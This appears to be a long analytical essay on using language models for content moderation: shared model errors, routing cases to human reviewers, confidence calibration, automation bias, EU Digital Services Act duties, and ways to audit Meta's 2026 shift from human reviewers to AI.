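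Evidence from other tasks suggests that models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. But the 60% figure doesn't measure how often two models are wrong about the same post, which matters more in moderation because a verdict usually has only one wrong answer.

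A forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), is closer to that question. It compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research with different questions, so the true gap could be smaller.

A majority vote among many models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went against it. This may be partly because weaker models outvoted stronger ones, so a vote among equally good models might do better.

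A platform can measure how much two models' errors overlap on its own task by collecting the permitted posts that one model wrongly flagged and running them through the second. If the second model normally flags 1.5% of permitted posts but flags half of these, it is not an independent check.

If many platforms use the same system, which researchers call *algorithmic monoculture*, its errors could also follow people from one platform to another. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would.

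Kim and colleagues illustrated the danger by simulating 20 firms that advertised a job with the same description. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would have excluded only 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% doesn't measure unfair exclusion.

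*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the usual objections to monoculture are weaker than they seem, and that it may not make exclusion from every opportunity more likely. In moderation, one clear advantage of shared errors is that a platform can correct them all at once. If a model misreads quoted insults, a better prompt may fix the mistake overnight, while retraining thousands of reviewers takes much longer.

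But the platform has to notice the error first. In late 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company called a very brief period. A jump like that is easy to see on a chart. A model that had misread quoted insults since its first day would produce no jump, so the platform would have to look for the error by testing the model on posts that quote insults.

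## Deciding which cases people should review

No large platform can afford to pay people to review every post, so each platform has to decide which posts reviewers see and what reviewers do with them.

### Four jobs for people

People can decide hard cases, hear appeals, check samples of the model's work and write the policy, and each of these jobs needs a different set of posts. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research showing that automation mostly moves human work towards tasks like these instead of eliminating it.

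A reviewer who decides hard cases needs the doubtful posts, their threads and enough time to read them. In an appeal, the user chooses the case and can supply facts nobody else has. For instance, the writer of the bus post could explain that the stranger was shouting at them. Someone checking the model's error rate needs a random sample, including posts the model passed. Policy writers need groups of similar posts on which the rules give no clear answer.

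A platform that uses one queue for all four jobs will get misleading figures. If reviewers overturn 30% of the removals that users appeal, the error rate across all removals may be lower, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. A queue of posts that the model classified with low confidence will also contain more errors than ordinary traffic.

Kath and colleagues describe language-model systems that summarise long comment threads or video transcripts for reviewers and draft explanations for users. Huang also wants models to separate hard cases from easy ones and gather context for the people who decide. This saves time, but the reviewer then depends on the summary. If it omits the earlier comment that shows who said "you cockroach" to whom, the reviewer may make the same mistake as the model.

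### Four ways to choose cases

The simplest rule is to send people the posts on which the model has low confidence. This works if the model's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. The rule misses high-confidence mistakes, and a model that consistently misapplies an exception may do so with very high confidence.

Sending posts to a human reviewer when two models disagree can catch some of these mistakes. But models often make the same errors, and a post that both misread in the same way won't be sent for review. Asking one model the same question several times is a weaker version of this check, because all the answers come from the same model.

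A platform can also send cases to people based on the severity of the penalty, so that a person approves every account suspension but not every warning label. This protects users from the wrongful penalties that would harm them most. However, a post that the model passes carries no penalty, so a missed death threat would never reach a reviewer. Small penalties can also add up to a suspension, and the person reviewing the account may see five strikes without knowing that the model made the same mistake each time.

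The last option is to escalate by type of rule. Huang points out that spam and copyright violations generally require less context than hate speech, so a platform might automate decisions about spam and copyright and send hate speech to people. One model's error rate can also differ greatly between rules. In a video test by the advertising-safety company Zefr, GPT-4o missed 8% of videos about drugs, alcohol or tobacco but 36% of those about death, injury or military conflict. A fixed list of sensitive rules still misses hard cases under rules that are usually easy, such as the "Napalm Girl" photograph under a ban on child nudity. It can also send reviewers thousands of obvious slurs.

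Meta describes hard cases as "severe, viral, nuanced, novel and complex", which combines several of these criteria. Huang, who quotes this description, considers it too abstract to apply. Virality, at least, can be measured, and it makes sense to check a doubtful post sooner if a million people are about to see it.

### Calibration and ranking

A platform that uses a model's confidence to choose which posts people review needs good ranking, meaning that wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. People often confuse ranking with calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The platform needs good calibration to interpret a confidence score as a probability.

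The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*. A tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 95% confidence and gets 75% right, then answers 40 with 70% confidence and gets 65% right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14.

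In *Safety-Flag*, Hu measured both properties on about 1,400 items from seven public datasets. The items include implicit hate speech, harmful requests to chatbots and descriptions of immoral acts, and half of them should be flagged. Six general-purpose open-weight models averaged 94% confidence but were right only 74% of the time.

A developer can reduce this overconfidence with *temperature scaling*, which divides the logarithm of the model's odds by a constant. With a constant of 5, for example, 99% confidence becomes 71% and 90% becomes 61%. Hu found that the best constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, depending on the model, and reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

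This correction doesn't change the verdicts or the order of the posts by confidence, since the answer that had 99% confidence still ranks above the one that had 90%. A platform that sends reviewers the tenth of posts with the lowest confidence will therefore send the same posts after the correction.

A correction to the model's confidence scores also won't hold on ordinary traffic if it is based on a test in which half the posts are violations. If 71% of the posts flagged at a certain confidence are violations in that test, only about 7% would be violations at the 2.7% prevalence in ModerationBench's random sample, assuming the violations and permitted posts otherwise resemble those in the test. The platform therefore has to recalibrate the model on its own posts.

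### Whether low confidence finds the errors

Hu also measured how many errors remained in the automated decisions if people took over the least confident ones. When people reviewed half the items, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%. The table shows what share of each model's errors would be in the reviewed portion, calculated from Hu's figures.

| Model | Error rate without review | Errors in the least confident 20% | Errors in the least confident 50% |
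|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 14% | 57% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17% | 42% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 47% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 34% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32% | 28% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 25% | 64% |

Reviewing a random 20% of cases would find 20% of the errors, so confidence is clearly informative. But it helped least with the models that made the most mistakes. Even for the best model, 16% of errors were in the half of cases where the model was more confident, which a platform using this rule would not review.

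Good calibration did not guarantee that a model ranked its likely errors well. OLMo had almost the lowest calibration error of the six models, at 0.127, but after people reviewed half its answers, it was still wrong on 25% of the rest. The models' ratings of their own confidence from 1 to 10 were better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. For all six models, though, those probabilities ranked errors better than either the ratings or agreement among five repeated answers.

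A platform may not have access to the model's probabilities, which are the better signal. The developer of GPT-5.4 mini, the newest model Hu tested for comparison, hides them, leaving only the model's own rating. The six main models are small and well behind the frontier. Newer models may rank their errors better, but *Safety-Flag* provides little evidence either way.

Overall error rates also don't show which posts people should review. Llama wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo missed 54% of harmful ones. About 85% of OLMo's mistakes in the test were misses, which reviewers would find among the posts it passes. But if only 2.7% of posts were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 95 wrong flags and 15 misses per 1,000 posts, so most of its mistakes would be among the posts it flags.

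Some of this behaviour depends on trivial details of the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's false positive rate on descriptions of immoral acts rose from 3% to 73%. A platform should test both letter assignments before it relies on the verdicts or confidence scores.

### Combining several signals

A platform can also train a second, simpler model to predict when the language model is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Zefr, did this in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Their second model used the language model's probabilities, its rating of its own confidence, and whether it had called a case inconclusive. They tested nine language models from 2025 or earlier.

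Ranking accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. On text, the model's probability alone achieved 82% to 91%, and the trained predictor achieved 86% to 93%. On videos in 12 languages, the probability alone achieved only 62% to 85%. The predictor improved the video results by two points or more for three of the nine models, made little difference for five and made them clearly worse for one. Confidence therefore seems less useful on material that is harder to interpret, which is where a platform most needs it.

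Asking models to reason step by step before answering increased their confidence without improving calibration, so Bachar and colleagues left those results out. A platform that turns on reasoning to improve verdicts should retest its rule for sending cases to human reviewers.

Their most useful idea for value judgements is to let a model give one of two reasons for being unsure. It can answer that the evidence is inconclusive, which sends the case to a senior reviewer, or that the definition is inconclusive, which sends it to the people who write the rules. The bus post could reasonably get either answer, because the thread is missing and Meta's policy doesn't define a "clear" intention. Models gave these answers on fewer than 5% of cases. Removing the answers from the predictor raised costs, so they carry some information, but that doesn't show how often a model chose the right one.

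The claimed savings are much less convincing, because the formula behind them counts the saving from each corrected error twice. For GPT-4o mini on text, Bachar and colleagues report an expected cost of $38 with the predictor and $132 with the best simple confidence rule. By their figures, leaving all 150 of the model's errors uncorrected would cost $127, or about 85 cents per error, and a review costs about 64% as much as an error, or 54 cents. The predictor escalated 148 cases, so the reviews alone would cost about $80. If each saving is counted once, the total is roughly $120, which is barely cheaper than no review. The simple rule's 331 reviews would cost about $180, before adding the cost of the errors they missed.

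Review can still be worth the money. Zefr estimated the cost of an error from the customers it expected to lose, which leaves out most of the harm to a user whose post a platform wrongly removes. If reviewers are always right, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do, valued in money, is greater than the cost of the review. For example, if the harm from a wrongful removal is valued at the cost of 20 reviews, a person should check any removal with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

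### One queue from a million posts

In the earlier example of a million posts, Gemini 3.5 Flash raised 18,100 correct flags and 14,800 wrong ones, and missed 8,900 violations. Reviewing all of the roughly 33,000 flags at 30 seconds each would take about 275 hours, or 34 eight-hour shifts.

Perfect reviewers would reverse all 14,800 wrong flags but find none of the 8,900 missed violations, because those are among the 967,100 posts that never entered the queue. User reports may reveal some of them, but the platform needs a random sample of unflagged posts to estimate how many there are. About 0.9% of unflagged posts are violations, so a sample of 2,000 would contain around 18. From those, the platform could estimate that it had missed between about 5,500 and 13,700 violations per million posts. The sample would also show what kinds of posts the model misses, though most of the missed violations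 would stay up.

Suppose the platform can review only about 10,000 flagged posts. If it chose them at random, reviewers would find about 4,500 wrong flags. It could instead run a second model on all the flagged posts and send reviewers only the posts that model wouldn't flag. If the second model confirmed 90% of the correct flags and half of the wrong ones, reviewers would find 7,400 wrong flags in 9,200 posts. The other 7,400 wrong flags would stand because both models had made the same mistake.

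The platform could also use the second model to find missed violations. If its overall error rates were the same as Gemini's, it would flag another 9,200 posts that Gemini had passed, of which about 1,800 would be violations. The platform would have to review about five posts to find each violation, and about 7,100 violations would still get through. Neither step replaces the random sample, because the models don't disagree on violations that they both miss.

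### When reviewers accept the machine's answer

Human reviewers make mistakes, and a model's verdict can influence their decisions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested this influence on 27 radiologists, who classified breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and about 45%.

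Moderators who see hundreds of wrong flags a day may learn to distrust the flags, but they also have much less time per case than radiologists. The table uses invented error rates for reviewers to show how much deference could matter in the queue of 33,000 flags.

| Reviewers | Violations removed | Wrongful removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the platform removes every flagged post | 18,100 | 14,800 | 55% |
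| Judge independently and are wrong 10% of the time | 16,300 | 1,500 | 92% |
| Accept 98% of correct flags and 60% of wrong ones | 17,700 | 8,900 | 67% |

The independent reviewers prevent nine in ten wrongful removals, but they also release 1,800 real violations. The deferential reviewers release hardly any violations, but they leave six times as many wrongful removals in place after the same number of reviews. A manager might still be reassured by their high rate of agreement with the model.

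A platform can reduce this problem by hiding the model's verdict and explanation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Reviewers who know that the queue contains only flagged posts can still guess the verdict. Mixing in unflagged posts makes guessing harder, and if the platform draws those posts at random, it can also estimate how many violations the model misses. To measure deference directly, the platform can take posts that a careful panel has found permitted, show a false "violation" verdict to some reviewers and no verdict to others, and compare their judgements.

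### How much better people are

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports a Zefr test that directly compared professional reviewers with models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The task was to identify content that an advertiser might not want beside its ads, in three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content.

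| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

Human review costs about 39 times as much as using GPT-4o mini, the cheapest model, and 35 and 17 times as much as using the two Gemini models that tied for the best score. All these models are now old, so the gap in accuracy between people and models may be much smaller today.

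Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly more of the unsuitable videos than people did, and its lower score came entirely from wrongly flagging suitable ones. This supports using a model to find possible violations and people to confirm them. Doing so would have saved reviewers little work in this test, because Flash flagged nearly two-thirds of the videos. It would save them far more on ordinary traffic, where violations are rare.

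Human review helped in some cases where the models made mistakes. All six models in the study flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two flagged a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer". People also made mistakes. One reviewer passed a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter, which all six models had correctly flagged.

The human score of 0.98 is probably too high. It reflects how often the reviewers' decisions stood when a senior member of the same team checked a sample of them. The senior reviewer started from a colleague's answer and so gave it the benefit of the doubt, which the models' answers didn't get. Zefr also works in the business that the study evaluates, but it uses both people and models, so it has no obvious reason to favour either.

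The test is also weak evidence about value judgements because most of its questions are factual, such as whether a video features alcohol. People might do worse on questions like whether the writer of the bus post made their intention clear, and a senior reviewer's opinion would then be a less convincing standard.

### The case for more human review

Huang argues that platforms have to earn users' acceptance by giving good reasons for their decisions and letting users participate, because neither a constitution nor voters gave them their power over what people can say. This argument doesn't depend on people being more accurate than models. Huang cites research in which users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have posts removed later, and other research in which people accepted algorithms more readily when they understood them and had some control.

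This is a strong argument for appeals and for public involvement in writing rules, but a weaker one for having a person decide each case, since a model can also give reasons and read a user's reply. Huang proposes that models help with both. People are still needed when a policy doesn't settle a case. If Meta's policy doesn't establish whether the bus post is "clear" enough, for example, a person has to decide what the policy should mean and be answerable for that choice.

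Human reviewers can also notice that a question is badly framed. A model prompted only to check whether posts contain a slur will keep applying that test, while a person who repeatedly sees it cause the same kind of wrongful removal can complain to the policy team, if the platform gives reviewers a way to do so.

### The case for less

In practice, much human review offers few of these benefits. A frontline reviewer who spends a few seconds on a post and cannot depart from the rulebook is unlikely to give the user a better hearing than a model would. Reviewers also disagree, so the outcome may depend on who gets the case.

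Reviewing flagged content can harm moderators. Levi and colleagues cite research documenting that disturbing material damages moderators' well-being, and Chakrabarti and colleagues describe cognitive and emotional overload. Sending every flag to a person increases moderators' exposure to such material. Delay also matters, because a threat can spread while it waits in a queue, and news that an event has been cancelled can spread while the organiser waits for an appeal.

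These are good reasons to automate clear violations, especially graphic ones. They don't justify removing people from appeals or random checks, which involve far fewer posts. The platform needs those reviews to find out whether the automation works. The objection about discretion also supports a different kind of human review, with fewer people handling fewer cases and having more time, context and authority. That would cost more per case, and a platform that cut reviewers without changing their job would get none of the benefit.

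### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act sets some minimum requirements. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official law database, lists it as in force. The text published by the Council of the EU contains these duties:

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 14 | Describe moderation tools in the terms and conditions, including algorithmic decisions and human review |
| 15 | Report at least once a year on automated moderation, including its accuracy, possible error rate and safeguards |
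| 16 | Tell people who report illegal content if automation handled the report or made the decision |
| 17 | Give users reasons for a restriction, including any use of automation to find the post or make the decision |
| 20 | Let users complain free of charge for at least six months, with qualified staff supervising the decisions |
| 21 | Cooperate with independent dispute bodies, whose decisions are not binding |
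| 24 | Send decisions and reasons to a public database, without personal data |

Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt from Articles 15, 20 and 21 and from the database duty. The Article 17 duty to give reasons still applies to them, but it doesn't cover deceptive bulk advertising.

The law doesn't require a person to approve a removal. Article 20 requires human supervision only when someone complains, because the platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". If the writer of the bus post never complained, a model could find the post, remove it and write the explanation without any person seeing it. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so some missed violations are reviewed again.

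Users facing account suspension get slightly more protection. Before suspending someone who frequently posts clearly illegal content, a platform must give a warning. It must then assess the case individually, considering how much illegal content the person posted, how serious it was and, where possible, what they intended. Article 23, which sets out these duties, doesn't explicitly require a human to make the assessment.

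Article 15 requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" but doesn't define them. In the million-post example, a platform could report that 2.4% of all its decisions were wrong or that 45% of its flags were wrong. A useful report would give both figures, along with the share of violations the platform missed.

"Supervision" is also open to interpretation, since a qualified employee might reconsider each complaint from the beginning or quickly approve a list of the model's recommendations. Platforms must publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed, but a low reversal rate could mean that the model rarely makes mistakes or that staff rarely disagree with it.

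## Checking a system in use: Meta's replacement of reviewers in 2026

A model that does well in tests before launch can do badly in use, because the posts, the rules and sometimes the model itself change. During 2026 Meta replaced much of the human review on Facebook and Instagram with language models. The company says the models make fewer mistakes than people, while some employees say the models often remove posts that should have stayed up. Meta has not published the data that would let outsiders check either claim.

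### From the announcement to the complaints

On March 19, 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) adds that the new tools use large language models and that the outside companies include Accenture.

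Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out the company's conditions for "AI-first enforcement". The technology must consistently do better than the existing systems in all of Meta's tests, and Meta compares the technology's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. Meta promised to keep monitoring each model after launch. People would still write the policies, evaluate the models and make the hardest decisions, including the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account.

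According to a June *Financial Times* report, summarised in Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review. Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. It had used Google's Gemini for this work but had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Insiders complained that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that Meta had too few measures of performance. Meta rejected the criticism and denied that its main motive was to save money.

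*The Guardian* published a fuller account from unnamed employees on November 25. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. One employee tried to contact particular teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. The employees said that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now found it much harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It called claims of political bias baseless and pointed out that users can appeal.

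### What an average improvement can hide

The 13% improvement is reported without the reviewers' original error rate, so it doesn't show how often the models are wrong. If 10% of the reviewers' removals were wrong, a 13% improvement would leave 8.7% of the models' removals wrong, and if 30% were wrong, it would leave 26%. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the published accounts don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

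The total number of mistakes can also rise even if the models make fewer per decision. If they make 13% fewer mistakes per decision but the number of decisions rises by more than 15%, more users will have content wrongly removed than before. Meta's figure is therefore compatible with the employees' complaint that fast systems spread errors more widely.

An average also doesn't show which rules the models apply well. Meta has published one result that shows how uneven the improvement might be. For adult sexual solicitation, its systems caught over twice as much violating content as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The table combines that result with invented figures for other rules.

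| Rule | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by models |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual solicitation | 300 | 120 |
| Hate speech | 100 | 150 |
| Everything else | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

The total number of mistakes falls by exactly 13%, although mistakes about hate speech rise by half. Meta required AI to do better in *all* of its tests, and an average can't show that it did.

Meta's other published gains also have little to do with contested speech. The new systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught, and helped reduce reports of impersonation of the most targeted celebrities by over 80%. They detected a stolen account by connecting a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. These results are valuable, but they come partly from examining more material and linking more facts than a reviewer can. The writer of the bus post needs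 a system that can tell complaint from abuse. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes a narrower claim Meta made in 2025, that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". Meta has not published a list of which areas those are.

Heise reports that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions on appeals. This could produce a model that avoids individual reviewers' slips but repeats the mistakes they share. In the case of the Argentine poem, a second reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. A model trained on that decision would learn that the removal was right, and a test that used the same decision as its reference label would count the model's agreement as correct.

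The figures may not describe the model now in use. Meta gave the same 13% and 10% in June, when it attributed them to tests since March, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Muse Spark came out only in April, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Rối loạn bên trong bộ phận kiểm duyệt nội dung của Meta* (2026), so the tests could have covered Gemini, Muse Spark or both. If Meta repeated the tests after the switch, it is unlikely that both numbers came out unchanged.

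### What employees can see

The employees are most credible about staffing and about the difficulty of reaching someone who can correct a mistake, because they experienced both directly. They are less able to judge the error rate, because staff who deal with complaints see many wrongful removals and few correct ones. Some may also resent a change that eliminated their colleagues' jobs, just as Meta has a financial interest in defending it.

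Even people inside Meta often can't tell what caused a particular mistake. In Arab 48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), employees described the systems as opaque. Language models work alongside older algorithms, and thousands of changing factors affect how the systems rank and classify posts. Some employees did not rule out political influence on the algorithms, but said it was hard to verify.

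Their complaint about languages deserves the most attention because it is specific enough to test. Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. Meta has not published error rates by language, so these figures don't show how well the systems judge content in each one.

### Counting takedowns

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the whole of 2025 and, according to Infobae, 514 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate therefore rose about fivefold. *The Guardian* also cited the group's figures but gave the second as 657, which is the total for all platforms, across 44 countries, and would imply a sixfold rise.

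Even the corrected figures don't show that language models caused the rise. Cooperativa's *Más de 50 organizaciones denuncian ola de censura en plataformas de Meta* (2025) reports that the group had counted only 81 incidents in 2024, so its figure had more than doubled before the March announcement. Many of the 2025 cases came from a wave of restrictions that began in October and affected more than 50 organisations, mainly concerned with abortion, reproductive health and LGBTQ+ people. Meta said it had restored over half of those accounts and that some suspensions were mistakes. AI could still have been a cause, since Meta was already testing the new systems in 2025.

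Legal demands can also increase takedowns. Meta told *The Guardian* that most of the account removals in Brazil followed court orders or electoral rules. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026) explains that India's government cut the time for obeying a takedown notice from 36 hours to two. Meta's restrictions under local law there rose from 41,400 items to 5.44 million in half a year. These figures count posts, not accounts, but they show how much a count can change without any change in a model's judgement.

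A monitoring group's count also depends on who contacts it. Publicity in late 2025 may have led more people to report their cases to Repro Uncensored. *Quarterly Report April* (2026), by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, similarly warns that a June fall in its own figures may reflect users' reporting habits rather than fewer violations of their rights.

Other evidence of harm is also incomplete. In June, the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, classed the rollout as a hazard because the news coverage described no actual harm. By July, Constantin's *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) had reported that the AI deleted accounts by mistake. Such reports show that the AI makes mistakes, but they can't show whether people would have made fewer. They are more useful as a source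 of test cases. A tester could mix the posts behind reported takedowns with similar posts that drew no complaint, then have both people and models judge them all.

### When AI also labels the samples

Meta plans to use AI to help measure prevalence, which could mean checking the enforcement model against its own verdicts. Suppose there are 10,000 violations, and the model removes 8,000 of them along with 1,000 permitted posts. Its recall is 80% and its precision 89%. If the same model then labels all these posts again under the same policy, it will probably repeat its verdicts. It would then label the 2,000 missed violations as permitted and the 1,000 wrongful removals as violations, so both recall and precision would appear to be 100%.

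Measurement in practice need not be this circular. A platform can label posts with a different model or more detailed instructions, and its samples will include posts that people saw before the enforcement system reached them. Because of those posts, measured prevalence can rise even if the measurement is circular. Meta reported that the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026, and attributed the rise to world events. A model could record that rise correctly and still miss every kind of post that it regularly misclassifies.

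Meta used to say that people measured prevalence by labelling samples by hand. Its overview for the first half of 2026 credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook but doesn't state whether people or AI labelled the samples. To make such a claim convincing, Meta would need to publish which model did the labelling, whether that model also enforces the rules, and how often people agreed with it.

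Pinterest's system shows one way to reduce the problem. Dobi and colleagues keep the labelling model separate from the enforcement models, whose scores affect only which posts enter the sample. Before they use a labelling model for a new policy, they compare its labels with the majority verdict of three people and test it on posts that policy experts have labelled. Once the model is in use, people recheck a random part of the daily sample. Before accepting a sharp change in the measured rate, the team relabels the same posts and sends those that most affect the estimate to experts.

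Pinterest is especially suspicious of increases, because labelling errors tend to inflate prevalence estimates for rare violations. A company that presents falling prevalence as a success has as much reason to investigate decreases. Separate models may also make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found in other tasks, so the random human checks remain essential.

### A sample for each rule and language

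A check that could settle the dispute would begin with random samples of removals for each important rule and language. Confirming a 13% improvement in every sample would be impractical, because if people are wrong on 10% of posts and models on 8.7%, detecting the difference reliably takes several thousand posts. But if the models are wrong on 20%, about 200 posts will usually reveal it. The check should therefore look for large failures of the kind the employees describe.

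A sample of 200 removed posts for each of five contested rules in each of 20 languages would contain 20,000 posts. If three experts each spent two minutes on every post, the work would take 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. A second sample of the same size, drawn from posts the system left up, would double the work. That sample should include a disproportionate number of risky posts, as Pinterest's does, so that it contains enough violations. Reviewing both samples would be a small expense for a company of Meta's size.

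After Meta removed a post about breast cancer symptoms, the Oversight Board had already recommended an internal audit that would continuously analyse a statistically representative sample. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* adds that platforms should keep evaluating how automated systems perform for the users most at risk. A sample that is representative of all posts may contain very few by those users, so platforms need to sample those users' posts separately.

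### Experts who don't know the verdict

The experts should come from outside Meta and speak the language of the posts they judge. They shouldn't know what the original decision was or whether a person or a model made it. They need to see the whole post and its thread, along with any facts about the account that the policy treats as relevant. They also need to be able to answer that the policy supports either verdict. If they gave that answer half the time on quoted insults, Meta should clarify what it means by a "clear" intention before blaming a model or a reviewer for mistakes on those posts.

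Outside experts depend on Meta for the material they review. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, reports in its *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) that platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts. A check of account suspensions would therefore require Meta to preserve the posts behind each decision.

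### The same posts for people and models

For a fair comparison, people and models must judge the same posts, because in daily work they get different ones. As models take over the routine cases, the remaining reviewers see a larger share of hard ones, and their error rate rises even if their judgement is as good as before. In this invented example, the model is worse than people on both routine and hard posts.

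| | Wrong on easy posts | Wrong on hard posts | Hard posts in the workload | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5% | 25% | 80% | 21% |
| Model | 6% | 35% | 10% | 8.9% |

A manager who compared only the last column would conclude that the model makes less than half as many mistakes and might give it the hard posts too.

The results also depend on the human reviewers' working conditions. Comparing the models with contractors who have seconds per post would show whether they beat Meta's current practice. Adding a second group of reviewers, with the full thread and enough time, would show how much better human review could be. Meta could keep both comparisons going by permanently sending a small random share of posts to people. If it dismisses most of its reviewers first, it will no longer be able to find out whether the models are still better.

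### Reading appeals with care

The number of decisions reversed on appeal depends heavily on how well the appeals process works, which limits its use as an easier test of accuracy. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts and receives appeals against 300 of the removals. If it answers half of the appeals and reverses 80% of the decisions it reconsiders, it will record 120 reversals. If it answers only a quarter, it will record 60, although it made just as many mistakes and left more of them uncorrected.

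Unanswered appeals are common in the cases that monitoring groups collect. Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored could document replies to only 98 of 296 appeals. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes an analysis of cases from 2021 to 2025 in which Meta left nearly half of 2,828 appeals unanswered. Meta was therefore already handling appeals poorly before the 2026 rollout, whether or not the rollout has changed that.

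A high reversal rate can overstate how often platforms are wrong. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in about 65% of cases where the platform had removed content under its rules on restricted goods and services. Users chose to bring those cases, so the rate for all such removals may be much lower. Reversals can also depend on publicity or personal contacts. EFF's *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information* documents accounts that Meta restored only after journalists drew attention to them or someone with a connection inside the company intervened. Users without such help might have equally good cases that never appear among the reversals.

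Meta should publish the number of removals, appeals, answers and reversals for each rule and language, and state whether a person or a model gave each answer. That would also test Meta's promise that people make the final decision on disabled accounts. Constantin reported in July that users could often appeal only to more AI. The promise and the report could both be true if most users give up, or Meta closes their case, before a person sees it. The Oversight Board recommended in June that Meta explain account decisions more clearly and provide human review in difficult cases. The outside experts should also review a random sample of rejected appeals and of removals that nobody appealed, to find mistakes that the appeals process misses.

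### Testing again after every change

Each test result applies only to the model, prompt and policy that produced it. Dobi and colleagues found that recall differed by ten percentage points or more between individual models, and they insist on retesting the labeller after every model update. An enforcement model needs the same retesting. When Meta switched from Gemini to Muse Spark, it should have run a complete new test, with results for each rule and language that outsiders could compare with the old ones. Part of each test should use recent posts, because a model may have learned the past decisions on older ones.

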